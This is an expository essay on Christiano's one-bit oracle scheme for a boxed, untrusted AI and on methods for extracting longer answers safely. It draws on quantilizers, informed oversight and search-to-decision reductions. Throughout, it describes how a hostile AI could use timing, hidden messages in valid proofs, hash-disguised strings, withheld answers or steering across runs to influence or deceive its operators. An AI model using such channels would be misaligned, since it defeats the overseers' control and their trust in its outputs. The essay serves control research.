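# Extending one-bit verifiable answers from an untrusted AI to longer answers

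## The one-bit scheme and its safety argument

AI boxing means running a powerful AI system in isolation, so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow output that people control. A boxed AI that only answers questions is called an oracle. Isolation alone does not make an oracle safe, because people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that a capable enough system could use its answers to pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its readers, or set off events that lead to its release.

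One way to limit an untrusted AI's influence is to shrink its answer. Suppose the AI has to give a proof to a simple program, and people see only whether the program accepted it. The AI can then influence them only through a single yes or no. But few useful answers are one bit long. Software, a design for a machine or a proof that mathematicians can learn from may run to millions of bits. Usually many different versions would pass the same test, so an AI with aims of its own can choose the version that suits it. Whether the safety of the one-bit answer carries over to longer ones depends on what makes the one-bit answer safe.

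### Christiano's set-up

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a scheme of this kind in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2010 (Christiano 2010). He presents it as a story about a genie in a bottle that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and is determined to destroy civilization. The genie can speak only through a filter that the bottle's owner controls. It stands for an *untrusted AI*, a capable system that people assume will pursue its own ends wherever the set-up leaves it a choice. The filter stands for a *checker*, a simple, trusted program that accepts or rejects what the AI submits.

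The operators first write a *specification*, a condition that a program, the checker, can test, such as being a formal proof of a particular theorem. They start the AI in isolation, able to send output only to the checker, and give it ten minutes to submit something. The checker tests any submission and reports a single bit indicating whether the AI supplied something that meets the specification. It reports after exactly ten minutes, no matter when the AI submits or whether it submits at all. The operators reward or punish the AI according to that bit and shut it down either way. If they have another question, they start a fresh AI.

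In the story, the reward is release into another world, from which the genie cannot touch ours, and the punishment is the fires of Mount Doom. In Christiano's software version, the AI wants a reward button to be pressed before a punishment button is. He needs an incentive like this because a hostile AI could otherwise stay silent and teach the operators nothing.

Some early readers of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* were confused that the AI is punished for every "no". An AI that searches diligently for a proof that doesn't exist is punished just like one that finds a proof and withholds it, because the operators can't tell the two cases apart. Christiano replied in the comments that punishing lies requires detecting them, and that he knew of no way to do that for a question in plain English. The operators need only a proof checker to reward a "yes".

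### Yes/no problems, certificates and search problems

The scheme works for questions of a certain kind, and complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems demand, has an exact description of them. A *yes/no problem* (in the textbooks, a decision problem) is a question with a one-bit answer that the question itself fixes. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives a small example, a logical formula in four letters, each of which may be true or false:

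(P or Q or R) and (not P or Q or not R) and (P or not Q or S) and (not P or not R or not S)

The whole formula can be made true by setting P and Q to true and R and S to false. P satisfies the first and third brackets, Q satisfies the second, and R being false satisfies the fourth. This assignment is a *certificate*, a string that lets a checker quickly confirm a "yes" answer without knowing how anyone found the string.

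A formula with four letters has only sixteen assignments, and a person could try them all. A formula with 300 letters has 2^300, or about 10^90, but checking one proposed assignment still takes a single pass through the formula. An untrusted but very capable AI can therefore be useful by searching for an assignment that a simple, trusted program then checks.

Complexity theorists collect the yes/no problems with quickly checkable certificates in a class called NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition). In Cook's formulation, a problem belongs to NP if there are a fixed number k and a checking relation R such that, for every instance w of the problem:

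the answer to w is yes if and only if some string y exists with |y| ≤ |w|^k and R(w, y).

Here |w| and |y| are the lengths of w and y, and a program must be able to decide R in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of the input's length. The bound on |y| keeps certificates short enough to read. The question "Does this theorem have a proof of at most n symbols?" meets these conditions if n counts towards the length of the input. The certificate is a formal proof, which a program can recognise in polynomial time.

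The definition requires a certificate for every "yes" answer but none for a "no". A single assignment cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable, and complexity theorists doubt that short certificates exist for such claims in general.

Every NP problem has a corresponding *search problem*, which is to find, given w, a y that passes the check, or establish that there is none. Goldreich (2005), in *On Teaching the Basics of Complexity Theory*, recommends that teachers start from search problems, because people look for solutions more often than they wonder whether solutions exist. The difference matters here because the yes/no question about Cook's formula has one correct answer, while the search problem has nine, since the checker would accept any of the nine assignments, out of sixteen, that make the formula true.

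### The premises

Christiano does not number his assumptions, but his argument that the one-bit report is safe comes down to five.

1. The reported bit is the AI's only channel to the outside. Timing counts as a channel.
2. The checker is correct. It accepts only what meets the specification, and no submission can make it do anything except accept or reject.
3. A "yes" cannot be false. If the true answer is no, there is no string that meets the specification.
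4. The operators destroy the certificate, and nobody reads it.
5. Before the run, people have thought through both outcomes, "yes" and "no", and can accept either.

The fixed reporting time is part of the first premise. If the checker reported as soon as a proof arrived, the AI could choose which of 600 seconds to answer in, and operators with an ordinary clock would receive about nine bits on top of the "yes". The AI could also choose the content of those bits, because the specification doesn't set when a proof should arrive. Reporting after exactly ten minutes removes this extra information.

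Heat and electromagnetic radiation from the hardware are harder to rule out. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted throughout. Nobody without the secret key could then tell the AI's run from that of a harmless program. The operators would decrypt only the result that had passed the check.

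The second premise drew the most practical objections. One commenter complained that the scheme pushes the whole difficulty into the filter, which has to recognise a proof of a famous conjecture while resisting an AI much cleverer than the filter's designers. Part of the answer is that checking a formal proof is mechanical. The program confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Another commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure checker impossible, but this confuses programs that check proofs with programs that search for them. Gödel showed that, for any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. That limits programs that search for proofs. A checker only has to reject a purported proof if a step fails, and Gödel's own argument relies on the existence of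 such a program.

Ordinary bugs in the proof checker are a more reasonable worry. In the same comments, jsteinhardt estimated that good practice yields about one error per million lines of code, which would give a program as short as a proof checker a 99.9% chance of having no errors. After another reader sent him evidence, he changed the rate to one per 10,000 lines. That implies roughly a one in ten chance that the checker contains an error, which is a high risk if the AI is looking for one. Christiano replied elsewhere in the thread that a provably secure checker for this sort of proof already existed. Even then, a checker that accepts a bad proof, which gives the operators a wrong "yes", should be distinguished from one that a cleverly built submission can take over, which gives the AI a new channel and so breaks the first premise as well.

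The third premise is that the question must have a sound proof system. In Goldreich's definition, *soundness* means that if the statement is false, the verification procedure outputs 0 for every string y. Because this covers every string, the argument holds however intelligent the AI is. Even a superintelligence cannot find an acceptable certificate if none exists. Questions such as "will this policy reduce poverty?" have no certificates of this sort, so the scheme doesn't apply to them. Even in mathematics, soundness depends on the axioms being consistent. If they contradict one another, every statement has a proof, and an AI that found the contradiction could get a "yes" to anything. Christiano acknowledged this when discussing the axioms of arithmetic, and said he believed in their consistency strongly enough to risk the universe on it.

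Christiano first considers a scheme without the fourth, in which the filter blocks everything except a correct solution. He immediately rejects it, because a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open conjecture about prime numbers, might also encode a threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. Destroying the certificate has to include destroying any copies, because a debugging log that somebody opens a month later would do just as much damage.

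The fifth premise relies on the answer being only one bit. The operators can consider two outcomes one at a time, whereas nobody can review everything a page of text might do to its readers. Christiano thinks the operators can also easily commit to a response to each outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same idea in a more general design, a "low-bandwidth" oracle that may choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe beforehand. In the extreme case, the list contains only yes and no, and they think it highly unlikely that either answer would lead to the oracle's escape.

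They also identify a kind of question for which even a short answer is risky, because giving the answer helps to make it true. If an oracle names the share that will rise next week, investors may buy that share only because the oracle named it. Whether a theorem has a proof, by contrast, does not depend on what anyone announces. People still have to consider what they would do with the answer. Learning that a widely used cipher has a short and simple break could be dangerous even without any deception, and operators who cannot accept that outcome should not ask the question.

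### What follows from the premises

When the true answer to a question is "no", there is no certificate, so the checker accepts nothing and the operators see "no" at the ten-minute mark, whatever the AI does. Christiano wrote in the comments that a genie in this position "has literally no agency".

When the true answer is yes but the AI cannot find a certificate, the operators again see "no". If it can find one, it can either submit it, producing a "yes", or submit nothing, producing a "no". Its only influence on the world is therefore that it can turn some true yeses into noes, and the operators have already decided that they can accept a "no".

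This safety argument doesn't depend on the two buttons. A single run is equally safe whether or not the AI cares about reward or punishment. The incentive affects whether the operators learn anything, and that part of the scheme failed. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all", after readers persuaded him that he could not count on an AI to answer whenever it could. His withdrawal doesn't affect the safety argument for a single bit.

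That argument, though, gives the operators no grounds to conclude from a "no" that no proof exists, and Christiano is careful to ask only whether the AI can *find* one. The argument also covers only one run. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Twenty yes/no reports have more than a million possible outcomes, too many for a committee to consider each one beforehand.

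### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

A stricter version of the design is the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the set theory whose axioms mathematicians commonly treat as the foundation of their subject. People write a theorem in the language of set theory before the AI starts. The AI outputs a string, and a verifier checks whether the string is a proof of that theorem from the axioms. The verifier outputs a 1 or a 0, and thermite then destroys the machinery.

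This meets the second and third premises about as well as anything could. The rules of proof are few and public, and a 1 means that the theorem follows from axioms mathematicians already rely on. A 0 means very little. To find out whether a statement or its negation is provable, the operators need two runs, one for each. Both may return 0 because the axioms don't settle the question, because the AI wasn't capable enough to find a proof, or because it had a proof and withheld it.

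People must fix the theorem in advance, because an AI that may suggest theorems as well as prove them can again convey much more than one bit. For example, it could propose a framework for building other AI systems, prove something true and reassuring about it, and leave a flaw in a part of the framework that the theorem does not mention. The verifier would still correctly output 1, because the proof would be valid. But mathematicians often do not know in advance which theorem they want, so critics who accept that the oracle is safe doubt that it is very useful.

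### False, selected and withheld answers

That last case contains no false statement, but the operators would be right to feel deceived. An untrusted AI can deceive through answers of this kind in three ways, and the checker addresses only one of them.

A *false answer* claims that the specification has been met when it has not. With Cook's formula, the AI might submit the assignment that makes all four letters false. The checker rejects this assignment because it makes the first bracket false. If the checker is correct and the question is sound, the checker rejects every false "yes", no matter how capable the AI is.

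A *selected answer* is a correct answer that the AI picked for properties the checker does not test. Nine assignments satisfy the formula, so if the operators were going to read the assignment, the AI could use its choice among the nine as a code. Even a perfect checker would pass whichever it chose, because all nine are correct. A choice among nine assignments can convey very little, but a proof of a million symbols has room for Christiano's encoded threat. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Vladimir Nesov asked why anyone would bother with such an elaborate procedure when an AI that fears punishment could just be asked for the answer. A commenter writing as jimrandomh replied that incorrect information was never the danger, and that an AI asked directly would choose from the possible answers one that is "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you".

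By destroying the certificate, the one-bit scheme prevents the AI from selecting which valid answer people see. All nine assignments produce the same "yes" at the same moment, so the AI gains nothing by choosing one over another. This protection is lost if the assignment has to be shown to anyone.

A *withheld answer* is a "no" that the AI causes by not submitting a certificate it could have found. The checker cannot prevent this, because it receives either nothing or junk and correctly reports that no valid certificate came in. Destroying the certificate does not help either. Soon after the post appeared, a commenter called apophenia pointed out that an AI can prove a "yes" about a logical formula but, as far as anyone knows, not a "no". The operators therefore cannot tell whether the AI is lying or failed to find a certificate, which gives the AI bits that it can set as it likes. It gets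 at most one such bit per question, and only when the true answer is yes and the AI knows it. Christiano meant his reward and punishment to take that bit away.

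## What changes when many answers pass the check

A one-bit report can establish that a theorem has a proof, but mathematicians usually learn more from the proof than from the fact that one exists. In the comments under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a reader asked what anyone could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they couldn't do by assuming the hypothesis. Another reader replied that such a proof would almost certainly require understanding deeper and more general structures. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made major progress on the modularity conjecture, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later. People have to read the proof to benefit in this way, and the one-bit scheme destroys it.

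### Correct answers that do harm

If the operators kept the checker but released whatever it accepted, it would, without making a mistake, let through both of Christiano's examples: the proof with an encoded threat and the galaxy program that is also a destructive AI.

A proof can carry a message because the rules of logic leave the AI many choices in how to write it. The AI can choose the letters for the variables and the order of independent steps, and it can add true lines that the argument doesn't need. If a proof has ten variables, each with its own letter of the alphabet, there are about 19 trillion ways to assign the letters. There are only about 5 trillion strings of nine letters, so the AI could encode any nine-letter word in the variable names alone. A proof checker would accept all of these versions.

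The galaxy program can do damage when somebody runs it, even if nobody reads it. Its specification might require its predictions to match the positions that astronomers have recorded, but a program can meet that requirement and also do anything else while it runs. The predictions themselves may also have hidden flaws. *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021) studies a malicious agent who builds a model that fits its training data and nothing else, yet is indistinguishable from an accurate one.

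Once the operators release the certificate, the AI has a second, much wider channel, and nobody can consider every valid proof in advance. A more reliable checker doesn't help, because accepting these answers was already correct.

### Counting the free choice

If a search problem has N valid answers, the AI's *free choice* is its room to pick among them, measured in bits as

free choice = log2 N.

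A problem with a single valid answer leaves the AI 0 bits of free choice. Cook's formula, with nine satisfying assignments, leaves it about 3.2 bits, and the variable names in the ten-variable proof leave it about 44. The logarithm is convenient because the bits from independent choices add up. Each passage that the AI can write in two ways without affecting the rest doubles N and adds one bit.

The number of valid answers sets an upper limit on how far the AI can steer the outcome. The AI has less choice if it can find only some of them. The number doesn't measure how much harm the AI could do, since a million valid answers may all be harmless, and a choice between two is dangerous if one of them is disastrous.

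Now take a problem with N = 2^20 (1,048,576) valid answers. The AI has 20 bits of free choice, as much as if it could freely set twenty yes/no reports. Suppose that one valid answer in a thousand, about 1,049 in total, would do serious harm. If the AI wants to do harm and can recognise a harmful answer, it will certainly submit one. If the operators could instead draw a valid answer uniformly at random, they would receive a harmful one with probability 0.1%.

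The gap between the two depends on how common harmful answers are:

| Harmful answers among the 1,048,576 | Risk if the AI chooses | Risk with a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0001% |
| 1,049 (one in a thousand) | 100% | 0.1% |
| 524,288 (half) | 100% | 50% |
| 1,047,527 (all but one in a thousand) | 100% | 99.9% |

If the untrusted AI chooses which passing answer to return, it can do harm even if only one of those answers is harmful. Choosing at random from the passing answers gives good protection when harmful ones are rare, but almost none when they are common.

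The operators have to supply the randomness themselves, because an AI told to pick at random could pick a harmful answer and claim the choice was random. They also can't list the valid answers and choose one at random, since they needed the AI to find even one. Christiano gets around this by using a series of yes/no questions to narrow the possibilities to a single answer.

A method might also remove most, but not all, of the AI's choice. Suppose the operators can narrow the options to 2^b valid answers drawn at random, and the AI picks one of them. The chance that at least one is harmful is at most 2^b times the chance for a single draw. In the example, the risk is at most 0.2% with one bit of choice left and about 3% with five bits. With ten bits, the AI picks from 1,024 answers, and at least one of them is harmful about 64% of the time. A little leftover choice is therefore tolerable if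 harmful answers are rare enough, but each further bit can double the risk.

### Canonical answers

The operators could instead fix a rule beforehand that picks a single valid answer, such as the first in dictionary order, as the *canonical answer*. If the AI has to supply that answer, and the operators have a separate proof that it did, the AI has no free choice.

In the example, the first answer in dictionary order is fixed, but if dictionary order has nothing to do with harm, the operators should put the chance that it is one of the 1,049 harmful answers at 0.1%, the same as for a random draw. Some natural rules, however, are related to harm. Suppose the task is to write a program that calculates drug doses, and the specification tests the program on a table of typical patients. The rule "take the shortest valid program" then favours programs that leave out whatever the table doesn't test,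 including an upper limit on the dose for an unusual patient. The rule would pick such a program every time, even without a hostile AI.

The operators also have to choose the rule without the AI's help, because choosing the rule would give the AI back much of its choice among answers. If the AI could choose from a thousand rules, each unrelated to harm, it would have about a 63% chance of finding one whose canonical answer was harmful.

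A canonical answer has an advantage over a random one when people ask the same question repeatedly. The rule returns the same answer each time, so repetition adds no new risk. If each answer is instead drawn independently at random with a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer reaches 50% after 693 draws.

### Taylor's bound on random selection

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), generalized the case for random selection in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, she was looking for an alternative to systems that maximize a score, because a score rarely includes everything people care about. For example, an AI whose only task is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

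Her alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution γ, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks one at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1).

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, and suppose c(a) is never negative. The top fraction has total probability q under γ. Picking only from that fraction therefore multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, which gives

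expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under γ.

If people's ordinary actions do little hidden harm on average, an action picked at random from the top tenth of them does at most ten times that much harm on average, and one picked from the top hundredth does at most a hundred times as much.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other strategy can offer a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose the operators know only that the average hidden harm under γ is at most k, and a strategy makes some action a t times as likely as γ does. As far as they know, all the hidden harm could come from that action, in which case c(a) = k/γ(a) and the strategy's expected harm is t × k. The only way to lower the guaranteed maximum is therefore to lower the largest t across all actions.

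The number of bits of free choice also limits how much the AI can multiply the expected harm. Let γ be a uniform draw from the N valid answers, so that each has probability 1/N. An AI that always picks the same answer raises that answer's probability from 1/N to 1, so t equals N, which is 2 to the power of the number of bits of free choice. With 20 bits, the AI can multiply the expected harm by up to about a million, which happens when exactly one valid answer is harmful and the AI picks it. If one in a thousand valid answers is harmful, and the harmful ones are equally bad, the factor is a thousand, as in the example.

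Carey also notes that plain sampling from γ, with q = 1, is the best policy when every action has the same score, because departing from γ then carries a risk and no benefit. A pass/fail check gives all valid answers the same score, so the operators have no reason to prefer some of them and should sample from them all.

The bound gives a weaker guarantee for canonical answers, because a rule that always picks one answer has the same t as an AI that does, and so the same worst case. Carey shows more generally that any scheme that settles on one fixed action can have unlimited hidden harm, even if it also gives weight to staying close to γ. A canonical answer is safer than one the AI chose only if harm is unrelated to the rule, which is an assumption about the particular problem. The operators can avoid that assumption by randomly shuffling all possible answers before applying the rule, since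 the first valid answer in a random order is a random valid answer.

The first assumption behind Taylor's guarantee is that hidden effects can only be bad. Suppose γ makes two actions equally likely, one with a hidden harm of 100 and the other with a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden harm is zero, but a quantilizer that picks from the top half may take the harmful action every time. Carey finds that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only sampling from γ itself guarantees anything. He thought it was still unclear whether the assumption fits any realistic and important task.

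Another assumption is that the choice happens only once. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Picking from the top tenth six times in a row can make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely as it was under γ, and the harm may come from the sequence as a whole. The same concern applies to a long answer that the operators assemble from parts.

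### When a typical valid answer is harmful

Even a solution chosen perfectly at random is, on average, as harmful as the set it is chosen from. In his 2010 post, Christiano claimed that his method for extracting long answers left the genie "exactly zero influence" over which solution people received, in a sense he found hard to formalize. But he conceded that people may still be in trouble if a generic solution is itself destructive. For example, almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity.

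A crude specification makes the example more plausible. Suppose it requires only that a substance leave no living cancer cells in the body after a month. Many poisons would pass, and they may greatly outnumber the drugs that pass and also leave the patient alive. A random draw from the valid answers would then probably give the operators a poison. Taking away the AI's choice of answer cannot improve this result, because the AI had no influence over it.

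Changing the base distribution, γ, might help. MIRI also gives the example of a system that could lower cancer rates by giving more people some other terminal illness. If γ reflects what people would do, this plan is very unlikely under γ, so a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it. A program that does its job by building a second, more dangerous AI might be similarly rare among programs that people would write. The operators could then draw from valid answers that people might have produced, instead of from all strings that pass the check.

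Taylor's bound puts a number on how much this helps. Treat the checker as the score, so that q is the proportion of people's proposals that would pass. Then

chance that a valid proposal is harmful ≤ (chance that any proposal is harmful) / q.

If one human proposal in ten would pass the check and one in 100,000 is harmful, then at most one valid proposal in 10,000 is harmful. That guarantee is useful, but at those rates people could check their own proposals until one passed and would hardly need an untrusted AI. They need one when almost none of their own proposals would pass. If only one in a billion would pass, the operators can guarantee a risk below 1% only if fewer than one proposal in 100 billion is harmful, and nobody could establish that about human proposals. For the hardest problems, the operators have to learn whether typical valid answers are safe by thinking about the specification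 itself.

### Why inspection does not reveal a selected answer

People might miss signs of selection in the AI's answer, although it would be simpler to let the AI choose and check afterwards. Christiano's *informed oversight problem* is how one agent can judge another's output when the other may know things about it that the judge does not. *Informed oversight* (Taylor, writing as jessicat, 2016) gives several examples in which the judge fails despite being smarter than the agent it judges. People examining a superhuman AI's work would be in a worse position because the AI would be smarter than they are.

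One of her examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves it and shows the judge only some of the squares. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions don't match those squares, so it cannot tell whether they belong to any full solution. In another example, the judge wants cat pictures without secret messages. It cannot distinguish a clean picture from one with a well-hidden message, so it must give both the same score. Traits of an AI model may similarly pass through a filter on its training data.

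Her clearest examples use a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The standard function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the operators want a random 256-bit string. An honest agent tosses a coin 256 times. A dishonest agent picks a secret string x, puts 111 in front of it, applies SHA-256 and submits the output. The two agents' strings look alike to anyone who doesn't know x.

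The judge could try all million or so possibilities if x were only 20 bits long, but a 128-bit x has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, too many for any computer to try. A string produced by coin tosses would have the hidden form with probability about one in 3 × 10^38, so the dishonest agent's string is an extreme case of a selected answer. If the operators used the string as a cipher key, a later copy of the same AI that could work out x would also know the key.

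A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* points out an asymmetry between these examples. The agent can prove that its Sudoku squares are good by revealing the rest of the solution. If the judge had wanted a string of the hidden form, the agent could prove that it had supplied one by revealing x. But there is no short proof that a picture has no secret message or that a string lacks the hidden form, only short proofs of the opposite. NP problems have the same asymmetry between "yes" and "no" answers. With the picture and the string, only the AI holds the proof that its answer is bad, and it has every reason not to reveal it.

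The operators might reward the AI for revealing what is wrong with its answers. The commenter on Arbital warns that if the AI also picks the answers, this encourages it to pick ones with a lot to reveal. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tries another approach, which assumes that the overseer can describe a set of possible pieces of advice, at least one of which would expose any concealment, and that the AI correctly understands how this oversight changes its rewards. In the SHA-256 example, the advice would be x itself. A judge who guesses a 128-bit x at random is right about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts, so the punishment would have to be larger by about that factor to deter the AI. Saunders acknowledges that more general cases would require a way to estimate the probability of detection.

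Taylor considers letting the judge see the agent's thoughts as well as its output. The judge could then see the agent choosing x, but only if it could interpret the agent's internal workings. She also considers rewarding the agent for generating its string in a provably random way. This works for the string, but she doubts that it would generalize well to very different problems. The operators don't need the agent in the string example, because every 256-bit string is a valid answer and they can toss the coins themselves. Tossing coins would almost certainly fail to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

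## Getting a long answer through yes/no questions

When typical valid answers are harmless, the operators want one that the AI did not pick, either a canonical answer or a random one. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a procedure for each. Both use what Christiano calls a standard trick, which is that finding out whether problems have solutions is almost as helpful as having the solutions. Complexity theorists call this a *search-to-decision reduction*, because it turns a search problem into a series of yes/no questions.

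Assume for now that the AI submits a certificate whenever one exists, so that every "no" is true.

### Prefix search

Prefix search spells out an answer from left to right. With answers written as strings of 0s and 1s, the operators proceed as follows.

1. Ask whether there is a valid answer of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the checker reports a "yes". Call that length L.
2. Ask whether there is a valid answer of length L that begins with 0. Write down 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no".
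3. Ask whether there is a valid answer of length L that begins with the bits written down so far, followed by a 0. Again write down 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no".
4. Repeat step 3 until there are L bits.

Each question uses the usual kind of certificate. For example, to get a "yes" to "begins with 001", the AI has to submit a complete valid answer that begins with 001. The checker confirms that the submission meets the specification and begins with those bits, then reports "yes" and destroys the submission.

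Suppose that the valid answers are 0011, 0110 and 1101. The operators get a "no" for lengths 1, 2 and 3 and a "yes" for length 4. They then ask four more questions:

| Is there a valid answer that begins with | What the AI could submit | Report | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0011 or 0110 | yes | 0 |
| 00 | 0011 | yes | 00 |
| 000 | nothing | no | 001 |
| 0010 | nothing | no | 0011 |

The search ends at 0011, the first of the three valid answers in dictionary order. The AI could choose between two submissions at the first question, but either would have produced a "yes". The search therefore leaves the AI no free choice over the final answer, whereas asking it directly for a valid answer would have left it about 1.6 bits.

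The search finds the first valid answer of length L for any set. At each step, if some valid answer continues with a 0, the first one does too, because strings with a 0 in that place come before strings with a 1. If none continues with a 0, the first one continues with a 1. The bits on the operators' list are therefore always the beginning of the first valid answer.

The operators choose the order of the questions, and a different order can lead to a different answer. Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 5*, describes the same search as a chain of circuits. Each circuit takes the bits found so far and computes whether the next one can be a 1. On the example set, his version ends at 1101, the last of the three.

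Step 1 also restricts the search to the shortest valid answers, which can favour harmful ones, as with the program for drug doses. The operators can avoid this by choosing a generous length beforehand, padding shorter answers with zeros, and starting at step 2.

A real AI will not find every certificate that exists. If it could find 0110 and 1101 but not 0011, an honest run would end at 0110. The AI's abilities therefore affect which answer comes out, even though the AI doesn't pick it. So Christiano promises only the shortest and earliest proof that the AI can find. He wrote in the comments that this is why it is so hard to define formally what it means for the AI to have no influence.

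### The cost, and why each question gets a new AI

Prefix search takes about 2L questions to find an L-bit answer, L for the length and L for the bits. The example took eight. After a "no", Christiano's version also checks that some valid answer continues with a 1, which is unnecessary if every "no" is true.

For a proof of ten million bits, the operators would need 20 million questions, which would take about 380 years at ten minutes each, one after another. They can cut the questions about length to about 24 by asking whether there is a valid answer of *at most* a given length, since each reply halves the range. They would still need the ten million questions about individual bits. The checker also has to read a whole submission each time, so its work grows with the square of the length. A commenter on the post thought that the checker's work would be easily manageable, and that the runs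 of the AI were more likely to be too expensive.

Prefix search can't save time by running the AIs side by side, because each question depends on the previous reply. In *Query Complexity and Error Tolerance of Witness Finding Algorithms*, Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe studied how many questions are needed when they must all be asked at once. In their model there is a hidden set of valid n-bit answers, and the questioner may name any set of strings and ask whether it contains a valid one. A questioner who can wait for each reply needs only n questions to find a valid answer. If all the questions must be fixed in advance, the questioner needs on the order of n², and they proved that no method can do substantially better.

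The extra questions are necessary because the questioner doesn't know how common valid answers are. If they are common, almost any large set contains one, so the reply is predictably "yes". If they are rare, the reply for a small set is predictably "no". A question is informative only if its set is about the right size, and there are about n sizes to try, each twice the one before. For the ten-million-bit proof, n² is 100 trillion.

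Using a fresh AI for each question is meant to keep any one AI from steering the whole series. Suppose instead that a single AI answered all the questions and wanted the operators to end up with 1101. It could withhold its certificate when they asked about answers beginning with 0, and then cooperate fully. They would write down 1, then 11, then 110, then 1101. The AI is rewarded only for a "yes", so it would earn two rewards instead of the three from an honest run, a small loss in exchange for choosing the answer. An AI that exists for only one question can gain or lose only one reward, and Christiano wanted it to care about that reward more than anything that happens later.

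Each question contains the bits found so far, so an AI can tell what the earlier replies were. The purpose is not to keep the AIs ignorant of one another. Christiano wrote in the comments that he could even let them coordinate freely, because each would still want its own release more than anything the others could offer.

### Narrowing the valid answers at random

Christiano's second procedure needs far fewer questions, but the checker has to release a whole message at the end. The operators add random constraints to the specification until only one valid answer meets them all and then ask for that answer.

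A *parity constraint* is a convenient kind of constraint. The operators toss a coin for each position in the string to decide whether to include it, and one more coin to decide between "even" and "odd". A string meets the constraint if the number of 1s in the included positions matches the result of the last toss. Exactly half of all strings meet a typical parity constraint.

For example, suppose the first constraint requires an even number of 1s in positions 1 and 4. Of the three valid answers, 0110 has none there and 1101 has two, so both meet the constraint, but 0011 has one and is ruled out. If the second constraint requires an odd number of 1s in positions 2 and 3, it rules out 0110, which has two. An AI that has to meet both constraints can then submit only 1101.

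The operators don't know how many valid answers there are, so they also don't know how many constraints to add. They can find out by asking the AI:

1. Find the length by halving the range, as above.
2. Draw a long list of random constraints.
3. Find the largest k for which some valid answer meets the first k constraints, again by halving the range.
4. Ask whether two *different* valid answers meet these k constraints. If so, return to step 2 and draw a new list.
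5. Ask for a valid answer that meets the k constraints, and release it.

Halving works in step 3 because the operators always apply the constraints in the same order. An answer that meets the first twenty also meets the first ten, so the replies change from "yes" to "no" only once.

The post only sketches this procedure. A comment adds that one or two solutions will remain, and that the operators can work carefully enough to make the chance of error negligible. Step 4 is one way to do that. Its certificate is a pair of different valid answers, which the checker can test as easily as a single answer. Without that step, the AI would have one bit of free choice if two answers remained. Stopping ten constraints too early would leave it about ten bits.

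### The chance that exactly one answer survives

Valiant and Vazirani (1986) introduced this way of isolating an answer in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*. They asked whether a logical formula becomes easier to solve if it has at most one solution. In general it does not, because adding random constraints to a formula with many solutions leaves exactly one solution often enough to reduce the general problem to this special case.

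Let N be the number of valid answers and k the number of constraints. Each constraint has an even chance of eliminating any particular string, so a string survives all k with probability p = 2^-k.

The calculation also depends on *pairwise independence*, which means that knowing whether one string survives gives no information about whether any other particular string does, so two given strings both survive with probability p². Parity constraints have this property. Two different strings differ in at least one position, and the coin for that position determines whether their counts of 1s have the same parity. The last coin determines whether even or odd counts pass. Two given strings therefore both pass a constraint with probability 1/4, the same as if each had its own coin.

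Now take one valid answer, x.

- It survives with probability p.
- It survives together with some other valid answer with probability at most (N − 1)p², because there are N − 1 others and each survives alongside x with probability p².
- It is therefore the only survivor with probability at least p − (N − 1)p².

No two answers can both be the only survivor, so the operators can add up these probabilities over all N answers:

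chance that exactly one survives ≥ N(p − (N − 1)p²) ≥ Np − (Np)².

Np is the average number of survivors. Each further constraint halves it, so some k always puts it between 1/4 and 1/2. In that range, Np − (Np)² is smallest when Np is 1/4, where it equals 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. Exactly one answer therefore survives with probability at least 3/16, or about 19%. Both Trevisan and Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 18*, use the same range and give the rounder bound of 1/8.

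In the example, with three valid answers and three constraints, Np is 3/8. The formula guarantees a 23% chance of isolating one valid answer, and with parity constraints the true chance is 29%. The formula guarantees nothing when the average number of survivors is one (Np = 1), because it allows for the possibility that survivors usually come in groups.

A 19% chance is enough because the operators can try again with new constraints. If they know the right k, 23 attempts reduce the chance of never isolating an answer to below 1%. In most failed attempts, no answer satisfies the constraints, and the operators lose only time.

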